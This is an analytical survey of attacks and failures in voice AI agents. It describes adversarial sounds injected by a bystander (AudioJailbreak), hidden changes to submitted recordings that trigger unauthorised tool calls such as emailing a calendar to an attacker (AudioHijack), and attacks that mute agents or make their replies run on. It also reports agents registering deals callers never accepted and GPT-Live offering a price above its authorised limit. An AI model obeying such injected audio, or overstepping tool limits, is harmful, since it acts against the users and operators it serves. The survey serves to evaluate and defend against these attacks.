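Chen and colleagues tested the bystander's attack on open end-to-end models, including Qwen-Audio, Qwen2-Audio, SALMONN and LLaMA-Omni. For the user's turn, they took 50 everyday questions, averaging 6.7 seconds, from VoiceAssistant-400K, a public collection of requests to voice assistants. They tried each question ten times and reported how often the attack succeeded, by trial and by question.

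An attempt counted as successful if the reply opened with the chosen phrase, which in the main tests was a rude refusal to answer. Getting a model to do this is much easier than getting it to explain how to commit a crime, because it only has to produce one fixed sentence, and safety training probably includes few examples of anyone trying to make a model swear at an innocent user. The results are therefore not comparable with success rates for harmful requests.

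In a further test on Qwen-Audio, the researchers tried eight other openings, including insults and a false medical claim, and these succeeded in 88.6% to 100% of trials. One opening, which the researchers classed as a leak of sensitive information, announced a phone number that the user had supposedly given. It succeeded in every trial, but only the opening of the reply had to match, so the model did not have to reveal a real number.

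### Known questions, unknown questions and GPT-4o

When Chen and colleagues prepared a separate sound for each question, the attack succeeded in nearly 100% of trials. A real bystander could not do this, because it requires knowing the question beforehand.

The universal sounds are a fairer test. The researchers report a success rate of at least 76% for the bystander's attack in their introduction, and at least 73% for the caller's and bystander's attacks together in their results section. The figures may differ because they were counted differently. Both appear to come from Qwen-Audio alone. When the researchers prepared a sound with only one example question, its success rate on other questions fell to nearly zero, so varied examples were essential.

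Other models might give quite different results. Chen and colleagues repeated the universal test on eight models, but only for the caller's version of the attack, in which the added sound plays at the same time as a harmful request. The success rate by request ranged from 30% on BLSP to 100% on Qwen-Audio and SALMONN. That version is harder because the model has to produce harmful content, but the range is still a reason not to treat 76% as typical.

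To test the attack on a model they had no copy of, the researchers prepared sounds on each of the eight open models and played them to GPT-4o-Audio, OpenAI's commercial model. The attack succeeded on 13% to 34% of questions, depending on which open model they used. The caller's version of the attack, which asked for harmful content, never succeeded.

The 13% to 34% figures are the share of questions for which at least one of ten trials worked. The success rate per trial could be anywhere from 1.3% to 13% for the lower figure and from 3.4% to 34% for the higher one, depending on how many trials worked for each successful question. A bystander usually gets one chance per question, so the rate per trial would be more useful.

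The GPT-4o-Audio test also used the undisguised version of the sound, in which a voice tells the model what to reply. In one published example, the plain spoken instruction failed but the adjusted recording worked, which suggests the adjustments helped. However, a user next to the device would probably have understood the instruction.

### Playing the sound across a room

Chen and colleagues tested the attack over the air in a 10-by-4-metre room with noise from an air conditioner, a clock, traffic and conversation outside. One loudspeaker played the user's question and another played the attack. A phone one metre from each loudspeaker recorded both sounds.

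On Qwen-Audio, the attack succeeded on every question when the loudspeakers were on opposite sides of the phone, and on 70% of questions when they were on the same side, at an angle of 60 degrees. The attack again had ten trials per question. Sounds not prepared for room echoes never worked, even with no limit on how much they could alter the recording.

The next table shows how the success rate fell with distance when the loudspeakers were on opposite sides. Each range runs from the lowest to the highest rate among the eight open models.

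| Distance | Success by trial | Success by question |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 metre | 66–84% | 94–100% |
| 2 metres | 40–68% | 40–92% |
| 3 metres | 22–44% | 30–70% |

At three metres, an attacker would fail on most single attempts. Like the GPT-4o-Audio test, this experiment used the openly spoken version of the sound.

The researchers used a questionnaire to ask 30 people about disguised sounds. When the sounds were based on music or environmental sounds, listeners judged that they contained no instruction about 90% of the time. For speeded-up speech, they judged 65% of the time that there was an instruction but its meaning was unclear. The recordings appear to come from the caller's version of the attack, and the listeners had not just asked a voice agent something, so the study does not show whether a user would ignore a burst of music after each question.

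Some disguises would fail against a cascaded agent. Speeding up the speech hid its content from a content filter that read a transcript made by the recogniser Whisper, but a cascaded agent relying on a similar transcript would miss the instruction too. The bystander experiments used end-to-end models, so they provide little evidence about cascaded agents.

### The time budget

The sound also has to fit into the wait without making it suspiciously long. Chen and colleagues add three delays:

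total delay = model delay + detection delay + length of the added sound

They put the model delay at 400 to 1,500 milliseconds. Their device, which used voice activity detection to notice when the user stopped speaking, took 25 milliseconds on average to start playing. The shortest sound they tested, at 500 milliseconds, worked every time for the versions based on harmless speech, environmental sound and music, and more than 80% of the time for sped-up speech.

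The totals are:

shortest: 400 + 25 + 500 = 925 ms

longest: 1,500 + 25 + 500 = 2,025 ms

The paper gives the longest total as 1,925 milliseconds, but the correct figure is 2,025. The error matters slightly because the researchers compare the total with a two-second limit on what users tolerate, and the corrected total exceeds that limit by 25 milliseconds.

Few people would notice 25 milliseconds. The limit comes from R. B. Miller's 1968 paper on computer response times, and users of current voice agents often wait more than two seconds anyway, as in the Spanish phone calls that Popoca Moran and colleagues tested. A slightly longer delay is therefore unlikely to reveal the attacker, although the injected sound might.

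A more serious problem with the calculation is that 25 milliseconds is the time needed to notice silence, not to determine that the user has finished. A device that reacts so quickly would also play its sound when the bank customer hesitates after "pounds". Chen and colleagues acknowledge the problem of pauses and say that voice activity detection can avoid false triggers by waiting for a period of silence, such as 500 milliseconds, but they do not add that wait to the total.

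The table below adds it. The agent may also wait 500 milliseconds after the injected sound before deciding that the turn is over. The model delay should include this wait, since it is supposed to be measured from the end of the user's speech, but the range comes from a comparison of language models' response times and may leave the wait out. The third and fourth rows cover that possibility.

| Where the extra 500 ms wait occurs | Shortest total (ms) | Longest total (ms) |
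|---|---:|---:|
| Nowhere | 925 | 2,025 |
| In the attacker's device | 1,425 | 2,525 |
| In the agent, after the added sound | 1,425 | 2,525 |
| In both | 1,925 | 3,025 |

Even these totals stop at the model's first piece of output. A spoken reply also needs time for speech synthesis and playout.

If the attacker's device waits for silence before playing a sound, the sound can miss the user's turn. When the agent and the device both require 500 milliseconds of silence, the agent closes the turn at 500 milliseconds and the device starts playing at about 525, just too late for the sound to join the turn. Chen and colleagues reply that the attacker can choose a shorter threshold. A threshold of 200 milliseconds, for example, would start the sound at 225, well before the agent closes the turn, but it would also make the device react to more pauses in the middle of a sentence.

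A device that waited for 200 milliseconds of silence would be too late against a faster agent such as TASTE2, which can close a turn after 100 milliseconds. An attacker could add software that judges from the words and intonation whether the sentence is complete, as some agents do. Chen and colleagues suggest this but did not measure how often it would be right or how long it would take.

### Does a late sound still work?

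Chen and colleagues argue that it matters little if an injected sound arrives after the user's turn ends. They say modern models keep taking in audio after that point, and interrupt or adjust their answers to include it. If so, a late sound could still change the reply.

None of the experiments tested this on a live agent. Most joined the user's question and the attack into one recording and gave the whole recording to the model, so no agent had to decide when the turn ended, and the sound could not arrive after generation had begun. The room experiment used real loudspeakers and a real microphone, but it also recorded the question and the attack together and did not measure what happened after an agent had closed a turn.

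The researchers varied the gap between the question and the sound. On Qwen-Audio, the success rate stayed close to 100% for every gap from 0 to 100 milliseconds, so the sound does not need perfect timing within a single recording. But a device that waits for 500 milliseconds of silence before playing the sound would leave a gap more than 400 milliseconds longer than any tested.

Evidence from models that listen while they speak is mixed. In DuplexJail, the same late phrase led to more harmful answers from the PersonaPlex models but not from FLM-Audio or BayLing-Duplex. This shows that a model can receive late speech without following it. The experiment does not measure how well AudioJailbreak would work if its sound were played late, because the phrase was ordinary speech rather than a specially prepared sound.

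Many agents also aren't full-duplex. If one treats a late sound as a barge-in, the model receives the sound after a partial reply instead of directly after the question. Chen and colleagues did not prepare or test their sounds for that situation. Their results are evidence for an attack that arrives before endpointing. A late attack is plausible, but whether it works probably depends on the agent.

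A bystander would need to play a short, disguised sound across a room after an unknown question, and no experiment tested all of these conditions together. The universal, half-second, room and GPT-4o-Audio results come from separate tests. Combining the conditions would probably lower the success rate.

### Earlier attacks on smart speakers

Attacks that add sound to someone else's spoken command predate audio language models. *PhantomSound* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2023) targets the speech recognisers behind voice assistants. The attacker secretly records a word the victim uses, such as "open", and prepares a very short sound that makes the recogniser transcribe a different word. The next time the victim speaks, a hidden loudspeaker plays the sound at the same moment.

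An image classifier given a blend of a cat and a dog still chooses a label, but Google's speech recogniser returned nothing when Guo and colleagues blended the spoken words "stop" and "backward". An attacker who changes a recording step by step from one word to another can therefore lose all feedback partway through. The researchers worked with the individual speech sounds inside the word to avoid most of these empty results.

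Preparing a sound that produced a chosen command took about 1,500 queries to the recogniser, or 25 minutes. Preparing one that caused any error took about 300 queries, or five minutes. The tests covered four commercial recognisers and five voice-controlled devices. The attack also got past three checks for a live speaker more than 95% of the time, because a live person really was speaking. That figure doesn't measure how often a device carried out the command.

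PhantomSound plays its sound while the user is speaking, whereas AudioJailbreak adds its sound after the user has finished. With an overlapping sound, there is no risk that the agent will end the user's turn before the sound starts, but the user may hear it, stop and repeat the command. AudioJailbreak gives this as a reason for its later timing. PhantomSound also changes the transcript, so in principle it could affect a cascaded agent's language model even though that model receives none of the added audio.

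*Analysing and Preventing Self-Issued Voice Commands* (Esposito, 2023) showed that an Amazon Echo Dot would obey commands played through its own loudspeaker. An attacker could deliver them remotely, such as through an internet radio station, or over a Bluetooth connection. After this initial step, nobody had to stand near the device or play anything into the room. Amazon acknowledged and partially fixed three vulnerabilities that Esposito found.

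This is a practical example of an attacker planting sound in media. The device treated its own output as a new request because it did not reliably distinguish that output from a person speaking to it. An agent that plays music or reads messages aloud has the same problem.

### Instructions hidden in a recording the user submits

Attackers can also avoid having to inject sound before endpointing by altering a recording in advance. A user may then give the recording to an agent to summarise a meeting, transcribe a voicemail or identify a song. The user delivers the attack by sharing the file, and the agent will probably process all of it.

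*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2026) presents such an attack, called AudioHijack. "Context-agnostic" means that the attacker does not know what the user will ask about the recording. The hidden changes resemble natural room echo rather than added noise.

The altered recording makes the model begin its reply with words the attacker chose, such as agreement to download a file. The model then continues as if the user had requested it. This attack resembles prefilling more than a spoken interruption does.

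The researchers tested 13 audio language models. For each reply they wanted to trigger, they altered a 15-second recording and tested it with 100 typed or spoken instructions they had not used to prepare it. The average success rate per trial was 84% to 94% for five types of misbehaviour that did not involve tools, such as false statements and links to fraudulent websites. SpeechGPT was the exception, at 15% to 42%. It represents sound with only 1,000 tokens, which leaves an attacker less room for fine changes.

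Three of the models could use tools: Ultravox, Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal and Mistral's Voxtral-Mini. The researchers gave them tools for searching the web, downloading a file, reading a calendar and sending an email. A trial succeeded only if the model called the right tool, wrote the call in a valid format and supplied the right details:

success rate = share that called a tool × share of those with valid format × share of those that ran correctly

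The table gives success by trial. For searches and downloads, each range covers two forms of the chosen reply: a ready-made tool call and a sentence agreeing to make one.

| Unauthorised action | Ultravox | Phi-4-Multimodal | Voxtral-Mini |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Search the web | 99–100% | 91–92% | 91–96% |
| Download a file | 86–100% | 78–83% | 89–95% |
| Read the calendar and email it to the attacker | 95% | 83% | 59% |

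Voxtral-Mini's 59% is the product of 0.63, 0.97 and 0.96, so nearly all of the failures happened before the model completed the calls. By default, the model often asked the user to confirm before sending the email, and these requests stopped more attacks than errors in format or detail did.

Each result appears to come from one altered recording tested with 100 different instructions. The tests are therefore good evidence that the attacker does not need to know what the user will say, but weaker evidence about how often an attacker could make a working recording from new material.

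### From local models to commercial services

Chen and colleagues then tried the AudioHijack recordings on one Microsoft service and two from Mistral. For each type of misbehaviour, they chose 50 trials that had already succeeded on a local model. Tool misuse succeeded in 58% of these trials on Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal service, 65% on Mistral's Voxtral-Mini service and 41% on its larger Voxtral-Small. The recordings worked on Voxtral-Small even though the researchers had prepared them on Voxtral-Mini, which uses a different language model.

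Selecting successful trials raises these rates. The five local tests of tool misuse averaged about 85% on Phi-4-Multimodal and 86% on Voxtral-Mini. If every recording that fails locally would also fail on the service, the rates without selection would be about 50%, 56% and 35%:

0.85 × 0.58 ≈ 0.50

0.86 × 0.65 ≈ 0.56

0.86 × 0.41 ≈ 0.35

These are still high rates for actions the user never requested. But the researchers sent recordings to the services through their APIs and supplied the tool definitions themselves. They did not attack a complete product, such as a bank's telephone agent or a smart speaker, where permissions and confirmations might have stopped the action. The attack also requires access to the internal workings of the target model or a closely related one.

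The researchers based their claim that the changes are imperceptible on acoustic measurements and did not run listening tests. The altered speech scored 3.16 on a standard measure of perceived quality, compared with 2.23 for the better of two methods that only added noise. For the new method, however, they compared the altered recording with a version of the original that already had echo. Listeners might still not notice anything wrong with a slightly echoing voice.

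AudioHijack would be hard to use in the gap before a reply. With Voxtral-Mini, a 10-second carrier succeeded at least 75% of the time across the types of misbehaviour, and a 7.5-second one succeeded at least 63% of the time. An unexpected sound of that length after a question would be obvious. Length is much less of a problem inside a submitted recording. The researchers altered 15 seconds of longer clips to try to make Google's Gemma-3n reply as though it could not hear the audio. The attack succeeded in 97% of trials with a one-minute clip and 58% with a ten-minute clip. Altering 30 seconds of the ten-minute clip raised the rate to 89%.

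## Making an agent stop, start early or never finish

An attacker can also do harm without getting the agent to say anything forbidden, by making it fall silent, talk over its caller or never finish a reply. Such an agent is of little use, even if every word it says is correct. Security researchers call this kind of attack denial of service. AudioJailbreak could serve the same purpose, since the rude refusals it caused left users without an answer.

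Agents also make many turn-taking errors when nobody is attacking them. The table separates errors that researchers have caused deliberately from those they have only observed as ordinary faults.

| Error | Usual trigger | What the caller hears | Shown so far as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering during a pause | Silence in the middle of a sentence | The agent talks over the rest of the sentence | Ordinary fault |
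| Yielding to a backchannel or background voice | "Mm-hm", a cough or someone else talking | The agent breaks off, then restarts or says something else | Ordinary fault, though attacks have silenced models in other ways |
| Ignoring a real interruption | Speech that the agent misses or misjudges | The agent carries on with its old answer | Ordinary fault |
| Failing to end a turn | A recording altered to keep the model going | An answer broken up by long silences | Deliberate attack |

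*Dual-Axis Generative Reward Model Toward Semantic and Turn-taking Robustness* (Chen, Ji et al., 2026) lists common turn-taking errors, drawn from public recordings of conversations and ten hours of human-machine dialogue. The list doesn't include turns that never end, so these are probably rare in ordinary use, although ten hours is too little to be sure.

### Answering during a pause

If the agent in the bank call mistook the hesitation after "pounds" for the end of the request, it would start talking just as the customer said "to my savings".

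In *τ-Voice*, Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They gave commercial voice agents 278 customer-service tasks in simulated calls with varied accents, background noise and natural interruptions. The agents interrupted the caller at rates of 14% for OpenAI, 21% for Google and 84% for xAI. In one call, the customer says there are two problems, and Google's agent says "Hello!" in the middle of the word "problems".

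Hesitant speech also causes turn-taking errors. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026) tests tool use with speakers who pause and correct themselves. Interruption rates ranged from 13.5% for GPT-Realtime to 47.9% for Ultravox, with a cascaded agent at 33.0%. Google's Gemini Live 3.1 often made the opposite error, giving no response in 22 scenarios.

*An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) presents a full-duplex system that took the turn in 17% of pauses in synthetic speech, compared with 58% for the next-best open-source system. But PersonaPlex and Moshi answered faster when the user had finished.

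No published attack appears to make an agent start speaking too early. A bystander would find this difficult, because the trigger is silence and a bystander can only add sound. A caller could do it easily by pausing, but would gain little from being interrupted.

### Stopping too easily, or not at all

An agent that stops for every sound will never miss an interruption, but it will also stop for sounds that need no response. In the tests by Ray and colleagues, OpenAI's agent responded every time the caller needed an answer, but it ignored backchannels, coughs and remarks to other people only 6% of the time. Google's agent ignored them 54% of the time and xAI's 57%, but they responded to only 69% and 83%, respectively, of the turns that needed an answer.

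The call with Google's agent contains both kinds of error. When the customer says "Give me a moment" to someone else, the agent breaks off its question and replies, "Sure, take your time." Half a minute later, the customer says "Yeah, that's it" while the agent is talking, and the agent continues its sentence.

*IHBench* (2026), a benchmark of how agents recover from interruptions, treats a failure to stop as annoying but recoverable, and rates stopping and then losing track of the conversation as worse. The worse failure also happened in the call with Google's agent. When the customer interrupted to say which problem to deal with first, the agent stopped but then said nothing for five seconds, until the customer spoke again.

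Anyone close enough to the microphone could probably stop an oversensitive agent by saying "mm-hm" at the right moments, with no technical skill. None of these studies tested this attack or whether an attacker could make an agent ignore a real interruption. The second attack could matter more if the customer is trying to stop a transfer.

### Three agents on the same Spanish phone calls

In November 2026, Popoca Moran and colleagues published a closer comparison, in which agents negotiated freight rates with a simulated trucking company. Two were cascaded agents, one built with the toolkit Pipecat and the other with LiveKit Agents, and both used the same speech recogniser, language model and synthesiser. The third was GPT-Live, which OpenAI says has no separate turn detector.

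One of the researchers recorded 47 lines of Spanish, and a program played them to all three agents. The calls did not go through a real telephone network. The five scenarios, each with eight turns, ranged from a cooperative carrier to an aggressive haggler. In a few turns, the program used fixed rules to choose the next line based on what the agent had said.

The researchers ran 90 calls per agent, all with default settings. If a call failed a technical check, they removed it and the matching calls for the other two agents, which left 77 calls per agent. They measured the delay from the end of the carrier's recorded line to the first sound of a substantive answer, as heard at the carrier's end. They had checked this method on a simulated agent with a known delay.

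| | Pipecat | LiveKit | GPT-Live |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Median delay heard by the carrier (ms) | 2,616 | 3,090 | 2,445 |
| Delay exceeded by one answer in 20 (ms) | 4,554 | 4,630 | 4,814 |
| Median delay according to the system itself (ms) | 2,371 | 2,417 | 800 |
| Part of the heard delay left out (ms) | 245 (9%) | 673 (22%) | about 1,645 (67%) |

GPT-Live had the shortest median delay, but its 171-millisecond lead over Pipecat could be due to chance. LiveKit was clearly slower because its audio travelled to a cloud server and back, while Pipecat ran on the same computer as the test program. Excluding transport time, LiveKit and Pipecat were almost equally fast.

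The toolkits' figures leave out most of this transport time because they cover only the period from when the software detects the end of the carrier's speech to when it releases the first audio of the answer. GPT-Live does not report a delay for each answer, so the researchers calculated the 800 milliseconds from its word timestamps. That result is close to OpenAI's published figure of 0.8 seconds. Most of the remaining wait, about 1,367 milliseconds, arose in the network and OpenAI's service.

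An operator who relied on the toolkits' figures would think that Pipecat and LiveKit kept callers waiting equally long, and could miss a fault or attack that delayed the audio in transit.

The study also shows that a wrong decision about a pause does not always affect the caller. Pipecat's detector ended the carrier's turn too early 513 times, but the software joined the pieces before answering, and the two voices overlapped only once in 77 calls. LiveKit waits for a longer silence and cut in only 43 times, but in 31.2% of its answers it wrongly predicted that the carrier had more to say and waited about 2.5 seconds instead of the usual 0.6.

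### An "ok" that closed a deal

To test overlapping speech separately, Popoca Moran and colleagues ran 15 more calls per agent. Once the agent had been talking for one second, the program played an interruption, a backchannel or nothing. In the table, a stop means the agent went silent for at least 0.7 seconds, starting within three seconds of the event.

| | Pipecat | LiveKit | GPT-Live |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
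| Stopped for an interruption | 26 of 27 | 22 of 22 | 25 of 26 |
| Median time to stop for an interruption (ms) | 344 | 878 | 1,242 |
| Stopped for a backchannel | 26 of 28 | 21 of 22 | 20 of 29 |
| Stopped when nobody spoke | 0 of 28 | 0 of 22 | 13 of 29 |
| On resuming, took the backchannel as an answer | 10 of 26 | 5 of 21 | 1 of 19 |
| On resuming, continued the sentence | 5 of 26 | 5 of 21 | 10 of 19 |

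All three agents stopped for real interruptions, but Pipecat and LiveKit also stopped for nearly every backchannel. GPT-Live stopped less often after backchannels, and some of those stops were probably unrelated to them, because it often paused mid-answer even when nobody spoke.

The agent's misunderstanding was more serious for the carrier than its pause. In one Pipecat call, the carrier had asked for 18,000 pesos. The agent began to say it could raise its offer to sixteen thousand and something, and the carrier said "Ok" over it. The agent stopped, registered a deal at 16,500 pesos and hung up.

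The mistake came from an error in the conversation history, which included a final question that the agent had never spoken aloud. The question asked whether the carrier agreed, and the language model treated "Ok" as the answer.

An "ok" spoken over the agent led to a registered deal in 3 of 15 Pipecat calls, 2 of 15 LiveKit calls and no GPT-Live calls. When other misunderstandings are included, 5 of Pipecat's 12 agreements were registered deals that the carrier had not accepted, as were 7 of LiveKit's 13 and 1 of GPT-Live's 10.

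GPT-Live also started early by speaking before a tool's result arrived. It did this in 65% of cases where it needed the tool to approve a price or other compensation. In one call, it offered 24,000 pesos, above the limit of 21,000, after the tool had rejected the amounts it tried.

These are small counts from one recorded speaker, and the researchers did not run statistical tests on the differences in registered deals. One person classified how the agents resumed. The researchers work for a company that develops freight-negotiation software. Even so, the recordings show that a single misplaced word can trigger an action. The "ok" came in the carrier's own voice, so the study does not show whether a bystander could close a deal by saying it.

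### LiveKit's figures for its interruption classifier

Both toolkits have settings meant to stop a backchannel from cutting off the agent. LiveKit uses the trained classifier that Campbell describes. It examines the first few hundred milliseconds of overlapping speech, including how sharply the sound starts, how long it lasts, and its pitch and rhythm.

In LiveKit's *Solving unwanted interruptions with Adaptive Interruption Handling*, the company gives these results for its own product:

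- With 500 milliseconds of overlapping speech, the classifier has 100% recall, so it catches every real interruption. Its precision is 86%, so 14% of the sounds it treats as interruptions are something else.
- It rejects 51% of the barge-ins that voice activity detection alone would accept.
- It needs a median of 216 milliseconds of audio to trigger an interruption and is faster than voice activity detection in 64% of real barge-ins.

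If these figures all describe the same set of sounds, about one in eight backchannels and noises would still stop the agent. Out of 100 sounds that would stop a simpler agent, the classifier rejects 51 and accepts 49. About 42 of those 49 are real interruptions (0.86 × 49), so it accepts seven of the 58 harmless sounds (51 + 7).

LiveKit doesn't publish the size of its test set or any results for sounds designed to fool the classifier. The Spanish calls don't test its claims either. LiveKit says the classifier is on by default for agents in its cloud or in development mode, but Popoca Moran and colleagues describe their default as a simpler rule that stops the agent after half a second of speech. Their agent may have run in neither setting.

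### Silencing a model on purpose

A language model normally finishes its output by producing an end token. An attacker can silence the model, without imitating a listener, with a specially prepared sound that makes it produce this token immediately. *Muting Whisper* (2024) describes such an attack on the speech recogniser Whisper. A 0.64-second sound placed before someone's speech produced an empty transcript for more than 97% of samples. A cascaded agent that received an empty transcript would have nothing to answer.

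*Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2025) extended the attack to audio language models. A 0.64-second sound did not silence Qwen2-Audio, but a 1.6-second sound produced empty output for 95.5% of recordings, and a 3.2-second sound did so for all of them. The same sound worked whatever the speaker said. The models were transcribing speech, not holding a conversation.

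Ma and colleagues also designed sounds to silence a model only for speakers of a particular gender or language. An agent attacked this way could fail for those callers while appearing normal to everyone else, including the people testing it.

A full-duplex model produces output continuously, so muting it means making it output silence. Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026), in *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness of Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Dialogue Models*, muted a model similar to Moshi by adding noise that the user's own speech should hide from human ears. The attack succeeded in 88.4% of trials, with success defined as the model being active in less than 5% of frames over ten seconds.

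Preparing the sound for these attacks requires full access to a model. Shamsaie and Modarressi also added the noise digitally in their test, and they don't report how well muting works in a room. The success rate of a related attack, which forces a chosen reply, fell from 91.7% to 46.3% in simulated rooms.

### Replies that do not end

The opposite attack makes a model less likely to produce its end token. In *Never Stop Speaking* (August 2026), Cheng, Xiang and colleagues altered recordings of ordinary speech with noise too faint for people to notice. They added it only where someone was speaking, because listeners might hear it in the silences.

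A simple model shows why a small change can have a large effect. Suppose the chance of ending is a constant p at every step. The probability that a reply has exactly n tokens is the chance of not ending for n − 1 steps and then ending:

P(length = n) = (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ × p

mean length = 1/p

If p falls from 1/200 to 1/1,000, the mean length rises from 200 tokens to 1,000, so the reply becomes five times longer.

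The researchers capped replies at 1,024 tokens and counted an attack as successful if the reply reached the cap. They altered 100 recordings from each of two public speech collections. The table gives success by recording.

| Model | Mean length, original recording | Mean length, altered recording | Success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LFM2.5-Audio | 198 tokens | 942 tokens | 87% |
| Fun-Audio-Chat | 214 tokens | 920 tokens | 84% |

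Random noise had no success and barely changed the length. On Qwen2-Audio, the attack succeeded with 83% of recordings.

The cap hides how much the attack changed the models. With p at 1/1,000, only about 36% of replies would reach 1,024 tokens. For 87% to reach it, p would have to fall to about 1/7,300:

(1 − 1/7,300)¹⁰²³ ≈ 0.87

This would give a mean length of about 956 tokens with the cap, close to the observed 942. The figure of 1/7,300 is only a rough estimate, because the chance of ending normally rises as an answer nears completion.

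The words in the longer replies stayed largely the same, but long silences separated them. A caller would probably think the agent was slow or the line was bad, while the operator would be paying for more than four times as much output. Memory use rose by a smaller proportion, from 8.9 to 10.8 gigabytes for LFM2.5-Audio.

OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) lists a price of $0.05 a minute for the voice model alone. At that price, keeping 100 calls open for an hour would cost the operator $300, plus the cost of any model behind the voice. Cheng and colleagues did not test GPT-Live, and a caller can also run up this bill by continuing to talk.

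The attack would be hard to use on a live call. It requires full access to the target model, and recordings prepared for one model succeeded only 7% to 13% of the time on another. MP3 compression weakened the attack, and telephone audio might do the same. The attacker would also have to play an altered recording instead of speaking. The researchers tested the models without the software that handles interruptions. A complete agent might stop an endless reply as soon as the caller spoke, but an attacker who wanted to waste the operator's money would stay silent.

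## When the manipulated agent can use tools

When a voice agent can use tools, a mistake in the conversation can lead it to change a record, disclose a private detail or make a payment. The language model writes the name of a function and the details to use with it, and ordinary software runs the function. The simulated bank agent in *Aegis* can read accounts, transfer money, freeze accounts and raise credit limits. A transfer request contains the two accounts, the amount, a note and a token showing that the caller passed the identity check. It has no field for the caller's hesitation or for a second voice that said "yes", so a mistaken request looks the same as a correct one to the bank's computer.

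### A correction that arrives half a second late

Suppose a customer with two bank cards asks the agent to cancel one. The agent names a card and asks whether to go ahead. The customer says "Yes, cancel it", and half a second later realises she meant the other card. The table shows what could happen next. The timings are invented, but the 950 milliseconds for the tool call is within the 0.9 to 1.1 seconds that Popoca Moran and colleagues measured.

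| Time after "cancel it" (ms) | Event | Protection that could act |
|---:|---|---|
| 200 | The agent closes her turn | **Second confirmation:** the agent repeats the card's last four digits and waits for another "yes" |
| 450 | The agent sends the request to cancel the card | **Lock:** the software holds the request for one second in case she speaks again |
| 500 | She begins to say "No, wait, the other card" | The lock is still holding the request |
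| 1,000 | The recogniser produces the word "no" | **Cancellation:** the agent withdraws the request |
| 1,400 | Without any protection, the bank's system cancels the wrong card | Too late for all three |
| 2,700 | The agent closes her turn and processes the whole correction | |

A lock adds one second to every card cancellation, even when nobody corrects it. Withdrawing the request adds no delay, but it works only if the agent reacts to the word "no" before the sentence ends. Asking the customer to confirm again takes the longest and gives them the most time to notice the mistake.

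The second confirmation also has to come from the customer, in answer to a question she heard. In the Spanish calls, an "ok" registered a freight deal even though the carrier had said it in response to something else. *PACE* (2026), which describes a system for tracking what a caller has heard, treats tool calls as risky because the unplayed part of a reply may contain the question on which the tool call depends. *DuplexLedger* (2026), a benchmark, tests whether an agent wrongly stores a backchannel such as "yes", or a bystander's remark, as a new fact about the task.

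### Starting a tool call before the user has finished

In the card example, the agent waited until the customer's turn had ended. Some agents start tool calls while the user is still speaking, to respond faster. Engineers call this speculative execution, because the rest of the sentence may make the call useless.

In October 2026, Jung, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Tool Latency in On-Device Cascaded Voice Agent Through Speculative Execution*,

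1. The user speaks, and the recogniser finalises the transcript.
2. The language model chooses a tool.
3. The tool runs.
4. The language model writes an answer.
5. The synthesiser reads it aloud.

Jung and colleagues moved much of the tool's running time into the first step. A set of simple rules checks the provisional transcript after six words, after every five further words and at pauses longer than 300 milliseconds. If the words suggest a web search, the software starts one. When the transcript is final, any finished results go straight into the language model's prompt. The user waits only for whatever part of the search remains:

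remaining tool time = max(0, running time − head start)

A ten-second search that starts nine seconds before the user stops speaking adds only one second to the wait. In one measured example, with a 15-second request and a search of about ten seconds, starting the search early cut the response delay from 17 seconds to 8.

Across the evaluation, the median delay fell by about a fifth, from 5.79 to 4.60 seconds, and the average fell by less, from 6.69 to 5.99 seconds. Starting searches early without changing the rest of the agent did not reduce the median delay, which was 6.03 seconds, slightly longer than the original 5.79.

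The researchers also tested 24 requests in which the speaker made a correction, withdrew a request, changed the topic or revealed the real request late. These represent people changing their minds rather than attackers, although the researchers call them adversarial. The software started 21 searches early, and all of them were wasted. This wasted only network traffic and computing, because the system could start searches early but could not change an alarm or a calendar entry early.

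*Speculative Interaction Agents* (Hooper, Kang and colleagues, 2026) turns the same distinction into a general rule. Developers label each tool by whether it only reads information or also changes something. Reads can run immediately. The agent can prepare a write, such as a transfer, but the software holds it until the user's final words have arrived and the model has finished revising its plan. With cloud models, the complete method made agents 1.3 to 1.7 times faster but slightly less accurate.

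The table applies this rule to a bank.

| Action | Can it start early? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a balance or recent transactions | Yes, once the caller has passed the identity check | The agent can discard the result |
| Freeze an account | No, although the agent can prepare the request | The bank can reverse it, but payments may fail in the meantime |
| Transfer money or permanently cancel a card | No, although the agent can prepare the request | The bank may be unable to reverse it |

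A read-only tool call can still cause harm if the agent says the result aloud to the wrong person. The call can also send part of an unfinished sentence to an outside search service.

Holding writes until the end of the turn would not have saved the customer's card, because she had finished her turn when the agent sent the request and made her correction in a new one. The rule protects people who correct themselves mid-sentence. *Voice Agents* (2026), a survey, proposes testing the whole race between action and correction by changing a request after the agent has made a plan, then checking whether the agent took any outside action before the correction took effect.

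### How often agents act on outdated details

Hu and Wang (2026), in *RASSG*, ran a controlled version of this race. They made synthetic recordings in which speakers changed a time, amount, place or contact partway through a request, and simulated the tools. A trial counted as a failure if an action with the old details went too far for the agent to stop, even if the agent later performed the right action.

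For a new call, that point depends on how long the tool runs and how long it accepts cancellations:

deadline = start time + the shorter of the running time and the cancellation window

If the bank in the card example accepts a cancellation until the tool finishes, the deadline is 450 + 950 = 1,400 milliseconds. The tool also needs time to acknowledge the cancellation. Hu and Wang assumed this takes 20 milliseconds, so the agent would have to cancel by 1,380 milliseconds.

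Their system starts a call after three successive recognition results give the same details. A small neural network then estimates the probability, p, that those details are or will become wrong. Just before the deadline, the system stops the call if:

cost of a wrong action × p > cost of cancelling + cost of lost progress × (1 − p)

Suppose a wrong action does 100 units of harm, cancelling any action does 5, and cancelling a correct one does another 5 because useful progress is lost. The system would then stop the tool call if p, the probability that the action is wrong, exceeded about 9.5%. A more harmful action would lower that threshold.

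| When the agent acts | Trials with an outdated action | Average delay in successful trials |
|---|---:|---:|
| After the user stops speaking | 0.58% | 8.68 s |
| After two matching recognition results | 50.00% | 3.95 s |
| At once, withdrawing the call if the details change | 50.00% | 3.48 s |
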